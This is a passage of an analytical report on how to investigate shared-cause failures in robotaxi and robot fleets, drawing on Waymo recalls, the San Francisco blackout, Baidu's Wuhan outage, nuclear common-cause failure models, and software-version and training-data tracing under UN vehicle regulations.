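The descriptions of the two freeway recalls overlap. Waymo's explanations in June included its software's failure to recognise construction zones. Wilkins quotes a similar phrase about the autumn events, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the phrase to the DMV but links it to the November defect report. If the wording is Waymo's, it suggests that the June remedy did not fully solve the recognition problem. The wording does not identify which part of the software was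 at fault.

Waymo's filing of a new report is weak evidence of a new defect. The fleet had grown, and the November recall includes sixth-generation cars, which the June recall did not, so Waymo would probably have needed a wider recall even if the flaw was unchanged. The November report also concerns closed lanes in general, which may include closures unrelated to construction.

An incomplete remedy seems more likely than an unrelated fault, because the cars made much the same mistake in much the same setting within about three months of returning to the freeways. The three entries on 9 November are weaker evidence for this than their timing suggests. Waymo described the 6 November update as a way to reduce how often cars met closed lanes, so it may not have changed what the cars did when they reached one.

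The school-bus behaviour also recurred after a fix, though possibly not because of the same fault. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the hotfix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA also wants to establish what caused the later incidents.

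At least one of them had a different cause. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent the company's remote staff a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The August 2025 fault, by contrast, was in software that misjudged whether the car was in the way.

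Whether the January event counts against the remedy depends on how the investigator defines the problem. In a December 2025 information request, NHTSA defined the behaviour under investigation by what the car does, such as passing a bus while its stop arm is out, which includes the January event. Waymo's defect report describes one mechanism inside the software, so the January event falls outside it. NHTSA's approach is better for protecting children, who are in the same danger whoever made the mistake. But a count of events under NHTSA's definition can't by itself show whether the hotfix corrected the fault it was designed to correct.

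The safety researcher Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not fully dealt with the problem. He is right if the problem is cars passing school buses. It is harder to say how far short the fix fell, because NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The period after the fix is also much longer than the period before it. The first known event came eight weeks before the installation was finished, and the query came almost a year after. Most of the incidents could therefore fall after the fix even if they had become much rarer.

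Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. Later improvements may have worked, but citations, like California's noncompliance notices, don't cover violations that nobody sees.

### Is "recall" the wrong word?

One objection to the word "recall" is that it makes a completed repair sound like a current danger. Most people think a recall means that a company takes a product back or asks owners to bring it in, but Waymo owns all its recalled cars and can update them without moving them. By the time it decided on the school-bus recall, every affected car had been running the new software for at least 15 days. The gap was 26 days for the towed-pickup recall and more than four months for the gates-and-chains recall. Waymo wrote that it was filing the gates-and-chains report "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations".

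The word "recall" misleads people. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) wrongly reported that the school-bus recall had removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road. ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025) added in its headline that the vehicles would remain on the roads. The recall-listing website advised readers to contact an authorised Waymo dealer for a free repair, although Waymo had told NHTSA that there were no dealers or owners to notify.

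The main argument for keeping the term "recall" is that a recall has legal consequences an ordinary update does not. In a letter about the gates-and-chains recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo that a manufacturer may not sell a vehicle or part with a reported defect until it has fixed the defect. That ban matters less to a company that keeps its cars, but the company must still send progress reports. The recall also puts the remedy and its completion date on record. In its school-bus query, NHTSA needed that date to separate incidents that happened before Waymo finished installing the remedy from those that happened after.

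A company can also recall software before it has finished a repair. When Waymo decided on the flooded-road recall, it had only restricted where and when its cars drove, using weather rules and map changes. For the closed-lane defect, it has taken its cars off freeways while it develops a remedy. These cars may still have the defect, and they are safe from it only as long as the restrictions work.

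A name such as "defect report" would be more accurate than "recall", if the legal duties stayed the same. A clear statement of the remedy's status would help more. Waymo filed two reports on the same day in November, and both were called recalls, but one described a fault that the company said it had already fixed and the other described a fault it had no lasting remedy for.

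## When do failures in several robots have one cause?

A company can report a defect only after someone decides that separate failures share a cause. Waymo decided this about 16 collisions with gates and chains, but nobody has publicly established whether its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in spring and autumn for the same reason. Nuclear engineers have worked on this kind of problem for decades because reactor safety depends on backup equipment, and a second cooling pump is of little use if whatever stops the first also stops the second.

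### The nuclear definition

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also looks for *coupling factors*, the links through which one cause reaches several components. If a maintenance manual gives the wrong setting for a valve, the error is the cause, and the coupling factor is that crews use the same manual on every valve. In the kerb example, the cause is the robots' misjudgement of the pavement's edge, and the coupling factor is Monday's update, which carried the misjudgement to all 1,000 robots.

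The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), through which nine countries pool records from nuclear plants, adds a time limit. Two or more components must be in a fault state "simultaneously, or within a short time interval", as a direct result of a shared cause (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026, *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*). The project also collects a wider class of events in which components are only degraded or beginning to fail. For these, the time limit is two inspection periods, which would be two months for pumps that staff test every month, for example.

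The time limit applies to fault states, which can begin long before anyone notices them. A backup pump has a fault from the moment its bearing seizes, even if nobody tries to start it for weeks. Similarly, the 12 delivery robots drove off the kerb at different times during the week, but all 1,000 robots shared the misjudgement from the moment they installed the update. A time limit on the drops could have split them into 12 unrelated incidents.

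### When a shared cause makes a failure reportable

*Licensee event report system* (eCFR), section 50.73 of the US federal nuclear regulations, requires a plant to report an event within 60 days of discovering it if a single cause disabled two independent trains or channels in one safety system, or at least one in each of several safety systems. A train is a set of equipment that can do a safety job alone, and a channel is the equivalent in instruments and controls. The rule covers systems that shut down the reactor, remove heat, contain radioactive material or limit an accident.

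By contrast, the rule's criterion for loss of a safety function does not require a plant to report the failure of one component if its backup was available. NHTSA's crash rule has no similar provision for shared causes.

Another part of section 50.73 covers a single cause that "could have prevented" trains or channels in different systems from doing their job. The NRC says this applies to events the first criterion misses, including some in which some of the affected equipment was still operable. The 988 delivery robots that had the defect but hadn't driven off a kerb were in a similar situation.

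Two details of the rule would cause problems if a regulator copied it for robots. The "could have prevented" criterion exempts failures caused by shared dependencies that are a natural or expected consequence of the approved plant design. Shared software is expected in every robot fleet, so the same exemption could exclude most of the failures that matter. A plant's report must also mention similar earlier events at the same plant, but not at others. If each city counted as a plant, a report on Waymo's freeway events in the San Francisco Bay Area would not have had to mention the earlier ones in Phoenix.

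### Beta and alpha factors

Engineers also estimate how much shared causes weaken a backup. The *beta-factor model* divides a component's failures into independent failures and those with shared causes, and beta (β) is the fraction with shared causes.

Suppose a plant has two identical backup pumps, either of which is enough. Staff test the pair 5,000 times, and each pump fails 50 times, or in 1 percent of tests. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail together about once in 10,000 tests. In fact they fail together five times, and investigators find a shared cause each time. Of each pump's 50 failures, five are shared, so β is 0.1. With *Q* for a pump's chance of failure, the model gives the chance that both fail as:

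β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 11 times the figure for independent pumps. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so a third identical pump would hardly reduce it. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every pump in the group.

The *alpha-factor model* drops that assumption and counts failure events instead of failed pumps. The tests produced 95 such events, 90 with one failed pump and five with two. The first alpha factor is therefore 90/95, or about 0.95, and the second is 5/95, or about 0.05. For two pumps, the alpha factors add little to β. With four pumps there are four alpha factors, so the model can represent a shared cause that disables only two or three of them.

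### Why these models fit a fleet poorly

Waymo's school-bus release ran on 3,067 cars and led to about a dozen known violations in about three months. β is close to zero if an analyst counts each violation as a failure of one car, because the failures then look independent, but it is 1 if the analyst counts the defect as the failure, because every car had it. Neither value helps predict how many cars will illegally pass a school bus next week.

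That depends on how often the cars meet a stopped school bus. For a defect that every unit has, a better estimate is:

expected failures = encounters with the trigger × chance of failure at each encounter

Suppose 1 percent of the delivery fleet's 200,000 kerb passes that week took place in low sun. The 12 drops then came from 2,000 low-sun passes, a failure rate of 0.6 percent. If low sun affects 5 percent of passes in winter, about 60 robots running the same software will drop into the road each week. The defect and the share of robots that have it will be unchanged, so β could not be used to predict the increase.

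The nuclear models also have a different purpose, which is to estimate the chance that a backup will fail along with the equipment it backs up. Robots in a fleet seldom back each other up, so one delivery robot in the road is dangerous even if the other 999 are safely on the pavement. Simultaneous failures matter most when they use up a limited resource, such as remote staff's time.

Nuclear plants provide little data on software. Of the 2,197 events in the ICDE database, only ten involve digital control systems. Five of those ten disabled every redundant component, compared with 8 percent of events across the database. Digital events were also about 16 times as frequent per recorded year of operation as events overall. Ten events are too few for a reliable rate, especially since the project added the category only recently, but one would expect this pattern when every backup runs the same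 program.

### Four explanations for a cluster

When several robots fail in a similar way, there are four main explanations to consider:

| Explanation | Pattern to expect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A shared defect with scattered triggers | Failures spread over time and place, but only on affected versions | Correct the software |
| A shared trigger with sound software | Failures close together in time or place, whatever the version | Change the outside situation or avoid it |
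| Failure of a shared service | Units that depend on the service fail at nearly the same time | Restore the service, or make the robots less dependent on it |
| Coincidence | No more failures than usual, with different causes | Repair each robot |

An older nuclear classification makes some of the same distinctions. *Study of common cause failures. Phase I* separates independent failures from cascades, in which one failure leads to another. It also has a class for "functional unavailability", which in nuclear usage means a component works but lacks something it needs, such as electricity. A robot whose software works but that can't connect to its server would be an example.

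Close timing is limited evidence of a shared cause, because coincidences are common in a large fleet. If a fleet has 52 unrelated breakdowns a year at random times, the chance that at least two fall within an hour of each other is about one in four. With 520 breakdowns a year, there would be about 30 such pairs. Amazon's two drones fell in Oregon four minutes apart, but the stronger evidence of a shared cause was that both had cut power in mid-air after wrongly registering that they had landed.

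A shared defect with scattered triggers can be the hardest pattern to notice. The school-bus violations happened weeks apart, and each could have looked like one car's mistake. A power cut or a lost connection is much easier to notice, though its cause may be no simpler.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for a reply.

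Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble during the first hours of the outage, which began to affect traffic lights around noon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stayed stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

This sudden change is typical of a queue. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, staff keep up and few cars wait long. If 12 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by two a minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to answer. A fleet that was working well can therefore start blocking streets without any change in the cars.

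The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) states that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The Voice also reported that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, but SFCTA says the company declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

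Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was apparently an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is largely right, since each car did what Waymo had designed it to do. But the design included the instruction to ask remote assistance and wait, which Waymo has since changed. The company can now tell its cars that a region has lost power, so that at dark traffic lights "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests.

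The stoppages therefore began with a shared trigger, the power cut, and grew when requests for help overloaded a shared service, the remote staff. Without the power cut, the cars would not have needed so much help. With more remote staff, or with software that asked for help less often, they could have coped with the same power cut. The power cut, the staffing level and the software all count as common causes, because the cars shared all three and most of the long waits would not have happened if any one of them had been different. Waymo could change only the staffing and the software, so those are the more useful causes to record against its fleet.

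### The stopped cars in Wuhan

A shared service failure probably caused the Apollo Go outage of 31 March 2026, although Baidu has not confirmed this. Wang said an automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was the more likely explanation.

A Chinese news article from July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), is more definite. It states that 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that made them stop where they were, but it gives no source for this. Wuhan's transport officials had promised in April to publish the results of their investigation. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific trigger or its corrective measures, although its cars were carrying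 passengers again in parts of the city.

A faulty software update is still a possible cause. It would have stopped the cars that had installed it, whereas a lost connection would have stopped the cars that relied on that connection, whatever their software version. Apollo Go also operates in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, but the reports describe stopped cars only in Wuhan. This suggests that a local service failed, but the evidence is weak because Baidu might have installed an update in Wuhan first. Connection logs and a list of each car's software version would probably show which was the cause.

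Even if the connection did fail, the way Baidu's cars responded to losing it was a second common cause. If they had been able to pull over without help, the same outage would have left far fewer of them in traffic. Repairing the network would have got the cars moving again, but it would not have protected them from the next outage. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, requires a car's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

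### Which cause should the record name?

A learned policy adds possible causes. Suppose the delivery company's engineers find that the training data included few recordings made in low sun. The training objective, the score that the policy learns to maximise, rewarded quick arrival and had no penalty for driving close to the edge. Version 41 was the first to misjudge kerbs, and nobody tested it in low sun before release. If any one of these had been different, most of the robots might have stayed on the pavement.

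The software version is the most useful cause to name on the first day, because the company can withdraw it. But the version doesn't explain the fault, and version 42 may behave the same way. Engineers can use the gap in the training data to work towards a repair. The objective helps them predict trouble elsewhere, since a robot that saves time by keeping close to an edge may do the same on a canal path at noon. A regulator may care most about the missing test, because without it other faults, unrelated to kerbs, could also get through.

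Identifying the data or the objective as the cause of a shared failure takes more evidence than identifying the software version. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, for example, the researchers tested their search for matching successes by switching it off, but they could only suggest that one operator's habits had harmed another policy. An incident report should mark each cause as tested or suspected.

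Recording these causes separately, instead of choosing one "root cause", would also help. The ICDE database already has separate entries for an event's cause, its coupling factor, how staff detected it and what they did about it. The project combined many countries' records and found that when every redundant component fails, the main causes are human actions in design or operation, not manufacturing faults. This is a reason to record the missing test even when engineers have already found the flaw in the policy.

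A label for a cause can easily be too broad. Some nuclear analysts sort causes into five groups: component, design, environment, human and other. Nearly every software defect in a fleet could go under "design", which would group a robot that misjudges a kerb with one that drops a kettle. Even "loss of remote support" would combine the failures in San Francisco, where staff had too many requests, with those in Wuhan, where the cars probably lost their connection. Hiring more staff would help only in San Francisco.

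Grouping by time and place can also merge unrelated events. In its filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., using the state's definition of a stop in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as erratic drivers or a congested merge. The point is sound, because a label such as "stops during the power cut" includes delays that would have happened anyway. But Waymo has an interest in making this point, and it didn't say how many of the stops took place at traffic lights that had lost power.

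A narrower label, such as "cars waiting for an answer at a dark light", would be too narrow, because it would leave out a Waymo car stuck behind one that was waiting. Version numbers can also be too narrow. If 12 robots in a continually learning fleet leave the kerb while running 12 successive versions, a record that treats each version as a separate cause will show 12 problems, even if all the versions inherited the same misjudgement.

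The choice of label also affects who has to act. After the Wuhan outage, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. This prevented other companies from expanding their fleets too. Such a halt is reasonable if driverless cars in general stop in traffic when they lose their connection, but much harder to justify if the only cause was a fault in Baidu's servers.

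### A working definition

A common cause is a shared condition without which the grouped failures would not have happened. Taken literally, that includes far too much. All 12 delivery robots had wheels, and none would have driven into the road without them. A more practical definition is that failures at two or more units have a common cause if:

- the same specific condition was present at each failure
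- somebody could change that condition and leave the rest of the situation as it was
- the change would prevent most of the failures while the robots went on doing their job

The delivery company could test whether version 41 meets this definition by driving robots with the previous version past the same kerbs in low sun, or by replaying recordings of the failures through both versions. At the failure rate of 0.6 percent, version 41 should produce about six drops in 1,000 passes. If the previous version had the same fault, the chance of no drops in 1,000 passes would be about 0.2 percent, so a result with no drops would be strong evidence that version 41 introduced the fault. The same result in 100 passes would be weak evidence, because a version with the fault would produce no drops more than half the time.

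The definition refers to "most of the failures" because some failures in a group may have a different cause. If worn bearings make one robot drop off the kerb in an average week, perhaps one of the 12 drops was unrelated to the update. The total doesn't show which one, so someone has to examine the individual robots.

Some failures have more than one sufficient cause. If a fleet's cloud server and its network both fail, restoring only one would leave the robots stranded. Neither failure would pass the test alone, even though together they explain the outage, so investigators need to test such conditions jointly. In San Francisco, by contrast, changing either the software or the staffing could have prevented most of the long waits. It makes sense to treat those stops as one group with two recorded causes.

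Knock-on failures need a separate label. A robot that stops because another robot has stopped in its path may have no fault of its own. The two stops belong in the same group because correcting the blocking robot's software would prevent both, but an engineer who searches the blocked robot for the defect will waste time.

Failures in different versions of a learning policy can have one cause if the fault persists from version to version. Engineers can check this by putting each saved version through the same low-sun test. If versions 41 to 52 all misjudge the kerb and version 40 doesn't, the 12 failures most likely have one cause, which entered with version 41. If instead version 46 passes and version 47 fails again, old recordings in the shared store may have reintroduced the fault, or a new fault may have produced the same behaviour. The test alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

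A common cause is hardest to identify when robots have diverged through their own learning. Suppose a company's home robots all start from one policy and then adapt separately. After a month, three robots in different houses begin to drop glasses. If the original policy also drops glasses in the same test, the robots probably inherited the fault. If it doesn't, they may have learned the fault independently, perhaps because the training method rewards speed more than a firm grip. The method would then be the common cause, even though the robots no longer run the same policy.

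The NRC faces a milder version of this problem when it groups backup diesel generators from different manufacturers. It accepts that different designs may weaken one coupling factor, but expects the generators to share others, such as environment and maintenance. Similarly, the grippers on all three home robots might be worn, or their owners might have bought the same slippery glasses. If engineers can find no shared condition whose removal would stop the drops, they should record three separate causes, however similar the failures look.

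## How can a failure be traced to a software version or to training data?

To find out whether version 41 made its robots misjudge kerbs, the delivery company must still have version 40, know which version each robot was running when it fell, and be able to recreate the scene. Some of this evidence disappears within minutes unless the company has arranged to keep it.

### What a company needs to record

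| Record | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| The version on each robot, with the time of every change | Whether the robots that failed were running the same software |
| Settings, maps and cloud services in use | Whether something outside the installed software had changed |
| Sensor data and the robot's responses, from before the failure until after it | What the robot detected and did |
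| Release history, with the purpose and test results of each version | What the engineers changed, and when |
| Data, settings and starting parameters behind each policy update | How the policy learned the behaviour |

Two different policies can end up with the same version number, so the number isn't always enough to trace a failure. If a training computer crashes after producing version 12 and restarts from a copy of version 11, the version 12 it then produces will differ slightly from the first. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would distinguish them.

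Records also have to match each movement to what the robot saw. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, every request for a movement carries labels for the robot's workstation, the current run of its control program, the attempt and the step. The reply repeats them and adds the policy version. If a control program crashes and restarts, a movement calculated for the old run can arrive during the new one. Without checking the labels, the system would record the movement with images it wasn't based on, and no error message would appear.

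Sensor data take up the most space. A typical phone-packing attempt in that system fills 1.58 gigabytes, so the 9,834 attempts in the 96-robot run would take roughly 15 terabytes for one day. These recordings probably leave out the larger camera images that the system cropped and shrank for the policy. Their size is about what the policy's input alone would need, which is three images of 224 by 224 pixels at each step. If the larger images weren't saved, a person standing outside the cropped area would be missing from the record, and engineers couldn't replay the scene exactly through a later version that used a different crop.

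### Comparing rates before and after a change

The simplest test uses only event counts, exposure and dates. Suppose the delivery fleet had one kerb drop in the week before the update and 12 in the week after, with 200,000 kerb passes in each week. If the update made no difference, each of the 13 drops was equally likely to fall in either week. The chance of 12 or more falling in the second week would then be about 0.2 percent.

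So something probably changed between the two weeks, but it may not have been the software. If the first week was overcast, version 40 could have the same fault but never have run in low sun. Comparisons after a repair can also mislead because companies tend to act after an unusually bad week, and the following week is likely to be better even if the repair did nothing.

A staged rollout removes much of this doubt because both versions run on the same days, but a small first group of robots may make too few passes to reveal a rare failure. Twenty robots make 4,000 kerb passes a week. At a rate of 12 drops per 200,000 passes, they would have a 79 percent chance of getting through the week without a drop. The company would have to wait more than 12 weeks for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

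Exposure also has to be measured from actual use, since robots in one fleet can do very different amounts of work. In the 96-robot run, the busiest robot completed 222 attempts and the least busy completed 45.

Frequent updates make the comparison weaker still. If that run had produced 20 versions, each would have had about 490 attempts. Suppose a fault raised the rate of some dangerous movement from 2 to 6 per 1,000 attempts. A version without the fault would produce about one such movement and a version with it about three, but about one in five of the faulty versions would produce one or none. Pooling the ten versions before the fault and the ten after it would make the difference clear, with about 10 dangerous movements in the first group and 29 in the second, but engineers would then know only roughly when the fault entered.

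### Replaying the scene

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data to the old and new versions and compare what each would have done. If, given the same images, version 41 steers over the kerb and version 40 steers away from it, the difference can't be due to the street or the weather.

This comparison is sound until the two versions act differently. After that, the recorded images show a path that one of the versions would not have taken. To continue the comparison, engineers need a simulator that moves the robot and generates what it would see next. In the simplest simulators, everyone else follows their recorded path and can't react to the robot.

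Replaying recorded traffic can produce crashes that would never happen on a real road. Suppose a driverless car and the car behind it are both travelling at 10 metres per second, with a gap of 10 metres. In the recording, the driverless car kept going. A new software version correctly brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and after 2.2 seconds the recorded car hits it from behind, because the recorded driver was following a car that didn't brake. An engineer who counted simulated collisions would rate the safer version as worse.

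Replay can also make an unsafe version look safe, which is more dangerous. If a pedestrian jumped back from the car in the recording, the pedestrian in the replay will jump back at the same moment whatever the new version does, so even a version that never detected anybody could pass. Simulated people who react are an improvement, but only if the model of their behaviour is good, and accidents often involve someone who behaved unusually.

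Replay therefore works best for faults that show up before the robot's path changes, such as a failure to recognise a sign. Even then, engineers have to replay data recorded upstream of the fault. Two Amazon drones fell in Oregon after an update that apparently made their height sensors more prone to error. If engineers fed the recorded height readings to the earlier landing software, that version might cut the power too, making it seem that the update wasn't the cause. They would need to replay the raw laser measurements that the sensor used to calculate height.

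Some learned policies are also partly random. The policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* starts from random noise each time it generates a movement, so it can respond differently to the same images. If a version fails in 10 percent of replays of a scene, ten replays will miss the fault about a third of the time, and 30 replays will miss it about 4 percent of the time. A replay might also fail to reproduce a failure caused by a late reply if the computer running it responds immediately. Most operations that returned movements to the robots took between 200 and 250 milliseconds, including any waiting.

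Once engineers can replay a failure, they can add it to a library of scenes that every later version has to pass, which is called regression testing. They should compare versions scene by scene, because two versions could each pass 980 of 1,000 scenes even if the new one fails 20 scenes that the old one passed.

There is little public evidence on how well replay predicts what a changed robot will do among real people. A company that relies on replay should check the predictions against the robots' later behaviour.

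### Changing one thing at a time

Replay can show that version 41 behaves worse than version 40, but a release may contain hundreds of changes. To narrow the search, engineers restore one component at a time to its version 40 form, such as the map or the program that predicts people's movements, and repeat the test.

This can still mislead if a failure needs two components together. Waymo attributed its school-bus violations to a new prediction method that interacted badly with an older feature for clearing the way for priority vehicles. If that explanation is right, tests with a stopped school bus would give these results:

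| | Priority-vehicle feature off | Priority-vehicle feature on |
|---|---|---|
| Old prediction method | Car waits | Car waits |
| New prediction method | Car waits | Car sometimes drives on |

Engineers who only switched off the older feature would see the failure disappear and might blame that feature, although it had worked before August. They need to test all four combinations to see that the failure comes from how the two interact.

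For a learned policy, the component may be a training setting. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested several settings by changing one at a time, with 16 robots packing phones. The success rate was 86.7 percent with the standard settings and fell to 57.5 percent when the system no longer added a second of movement on either side of each matched segment. It fell to 70.8 percent when the system forgot earlier matches faster, and to 82.5 percent when it forgot them more slowly. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so chance could explain the drop to 82.5 percent but not the drop to 57.5 percent.

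Changing the training settings in these experiments also changes the data, because a policy trained with different settings moves the robots differently and so collects different experience. Part of the drop to 57.5 percent may have come from worse recordings. Retraining on one fixed set of recordings would separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the data, though it would no longer reproduce how the fleet learns.

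### Searching the fleet's logs

A search for near-identical events shows how widespread a problem is. It can find near misses that nobody reported and cases where robots handled the same situation without failing. The delivery company needs both to calculate how often its robots fail in low sun.

The 96-robot system already uses a suitable search method in training to match failures with similar successes. For each frame of the failure, the match may move forward one or two frames in the successful attempt, so the search can find the same sequence even if the successful robot moved at half the speed. An investigator could use this method to look for other failures, if the company had kept the recordings.

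The system always returns the ten closest matches, even if none of them is close. That does little harm in training, but an investigator who counted all ten as repeats could mistake a single failure for a pattern. The search therefore needs a cut-off, and someone has to check a sample of the matches by eye. Searching raw images is also better than searching the robot's own descriptions of them, because a search for "kerb" will miss the events where the software failed to recognise one, which are the events the investigator needs to find.

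### From a policy back to its training data

The most direct way to test whether a group of recordings caused a fault is to remove the group, retrain the policy and see whether the fault disappears. Engineers can't do this for every possible group, so they first need to identify the groups most likely to be responsible.

One common method compares *gradients*, the directions in which training on a recording would push the policy's parameters. For a recording *z* and a failed movement *f*, it adds up a score over the saved versions of the policy:

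influence of *z* on *f* ≈ sum of (step size × gradient for *z* · gradient for *f*)

The dot stands for a product that is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. A high total suggests that training on *z* made the failed movement more likely. The total is only an estimate, and it tends to pick out recordings that resemble the failure, some of which may be harmless. It also can't identify missing data. If the delivery robots misjudge kerbs because the company had few recordings in low sun, there may be no recording that caused the fault. Engineers would have to add low-sun recordings and see whether the fault goes away.

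A list of the stored recordings doesn't show how much each one mattered either. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* chooses some recordings far more often than others, and their weights change quickly. After each successful search, a recording that doesn't match keeps 88 percent of its weight, so 36 searches reduce it to about 1 percent. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute. If one in ten failed and a single store handled all the resulting searches, a recording's weight could fall that far in 15 minutes. An investigator would need a log of every search, because the weights at the end of the day would show only the most recent priorities.

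The fault may also come from training done before the robots began filling the store, and the researchers did not copy the earlier human demonstrations and corrections into it. During the correction stage, the system also skipped some of the examples that the policy reproduced worst but left them in the dataset. A complete investigation would need the earlier data, a record of which examples the training used, and perhaps help from the supplier that trained the original model.

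The stool-assembly policy that got much worse had learned from one operator's corrections on one robot, so either the operator's habits or the robot's surroundings could have caused the decline. Training once with a second operator on the original robot, and once with the original operator on a second robot, would help show which.

### What UN Regulation No. 156 requires

Makers of road vehicles already have to keep some of these records in countries that apply *UN Regulation No. 156*, which covers software updates for cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles. For each update, the maker must record:

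- the hardware and software versions of approved systems before and after the update
- the vehicles the update is for, and whether it is compatible with their last known configuration
- its purpose and the functions it may affect
- confirmation that it passed the maker's checks

The Regulation also provides for an identifier, the RXSWIN, for the software relevant to a vehicle's approval under one particular UN regulation. The X stands for that regulation's number. The maker must keep a register of the software versions and checksums for each identifier.

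The identifier has to change only when an update leads to a new or extended approval, so different software versions can share one. For example, an update could make a car slightly worse at recognising closed lanes without affecting its approval, and the identifier could stay the same. An investigator who read it from the car's diagnostic port might conclude that the two versions were identical, although the maker's register would show the difference.

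The list of vehicles also shows only which ones the maker intended to update, not when each one installed the new version. Waymo's school-bus hotfix took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, and such a list wouldn't have shown which software a car in Austin was running on a given afternoon. The Regulation defines an update as a package that upgrades software, including its configuration parameters. New policy parameters sent to a car would fit that definition, but it is less clear that a change on a remote server would.

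Governments are extending the identifier system. The UN forum on vehicle rules has adopted a first series of amendments, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Under an interpretation described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a maker that updates vehicles already on the road would need an identifier for every approval it assesses for the update, unless it plans no updates for the vehicle system concerned. A May 2026 proposal would add software identification provisions to 13 UN regulations, including those on braking, steering and automated lane-keeping, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would make it easier to tell which approved software a vehicle had, but it wouldn't by itself give every release a new identifier.

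### Event recorders and the ethical black box

An ordinary event data recorder in a car stores a few seconds of data about a crash, such as speed and braking. In March 2026 Britain proposed a supplement on the use of RXSWIN, a software identifier, in the UN regulation for these recorders, GlobalAutoRegs reports. If the recorder stored the identifier with each crash, investigators wouldn't have to work out later which software the car was running, though the identifier would still be imprecise.

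UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires a separate recorder for the automated system. The recorder logs events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvres, and the software present at each event has to be identifiable. These records help establish whether the system or the driver was in control, but they don't include the camera images that engineers would need for a replay.

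Most other robots have no equivalent rule. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard recorder, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, for robots that interact with people. It would store what the robot sensed, the commands it sent to its motors, how the motors moved, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. Data would flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder couldn't affect the robot's behaviour. An earlier paper, *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), also proposed logging the state of the robot's internet connection. Such a log from each stopped car in Wuhan would have shown whether the car had lost contact before it stopped.

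The draft standard would be less useful for a fleet that changes often. It allows only one record of the robot's identity, in which the version is optional. Winfield and colleagues give an example for a Nao robot in which the version is "4", which appears to be the model and not the software. If a robot replaced that record after an update, the earlier version would be lost. The sensor, motor and decision fields are also optional, so a recorder could meet the standard while storing little more than the time. When the recorder's memory is full, it overwrites the oldest data.

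A small change would solve the version problem: the robot could store its policy version in the manufacturer-defined field that each data record allows. Recording the version matters more for learned policies than for conventional software, because a policy that turns images directly into joint movements may not produce a reason that can be recorded in the "decision" field. Investigators would have to run the same version again to learn why the robot acted as it did.

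### Confidential version names

The US crash order requires companies to state the automated driving system's version in each report. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the version confidential, along with the written description of the crash and whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for. They have to justify the request, and NHTSA can refuse it. NHTSA receives the full report either way, so it can still group crashes by version.

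Outside researchers often can't trace a failure to a software version or to training data. Suppose 40 taxis scrape parked cars in a week when half the fleet has a new release. If the version is blacked out in the incident reports, a researcher can't tell whether the new release caused all 40 scrapes or only 20. The public may not learn which releases were faulty until the company files a defect report, and by then an independent warning is of little use.

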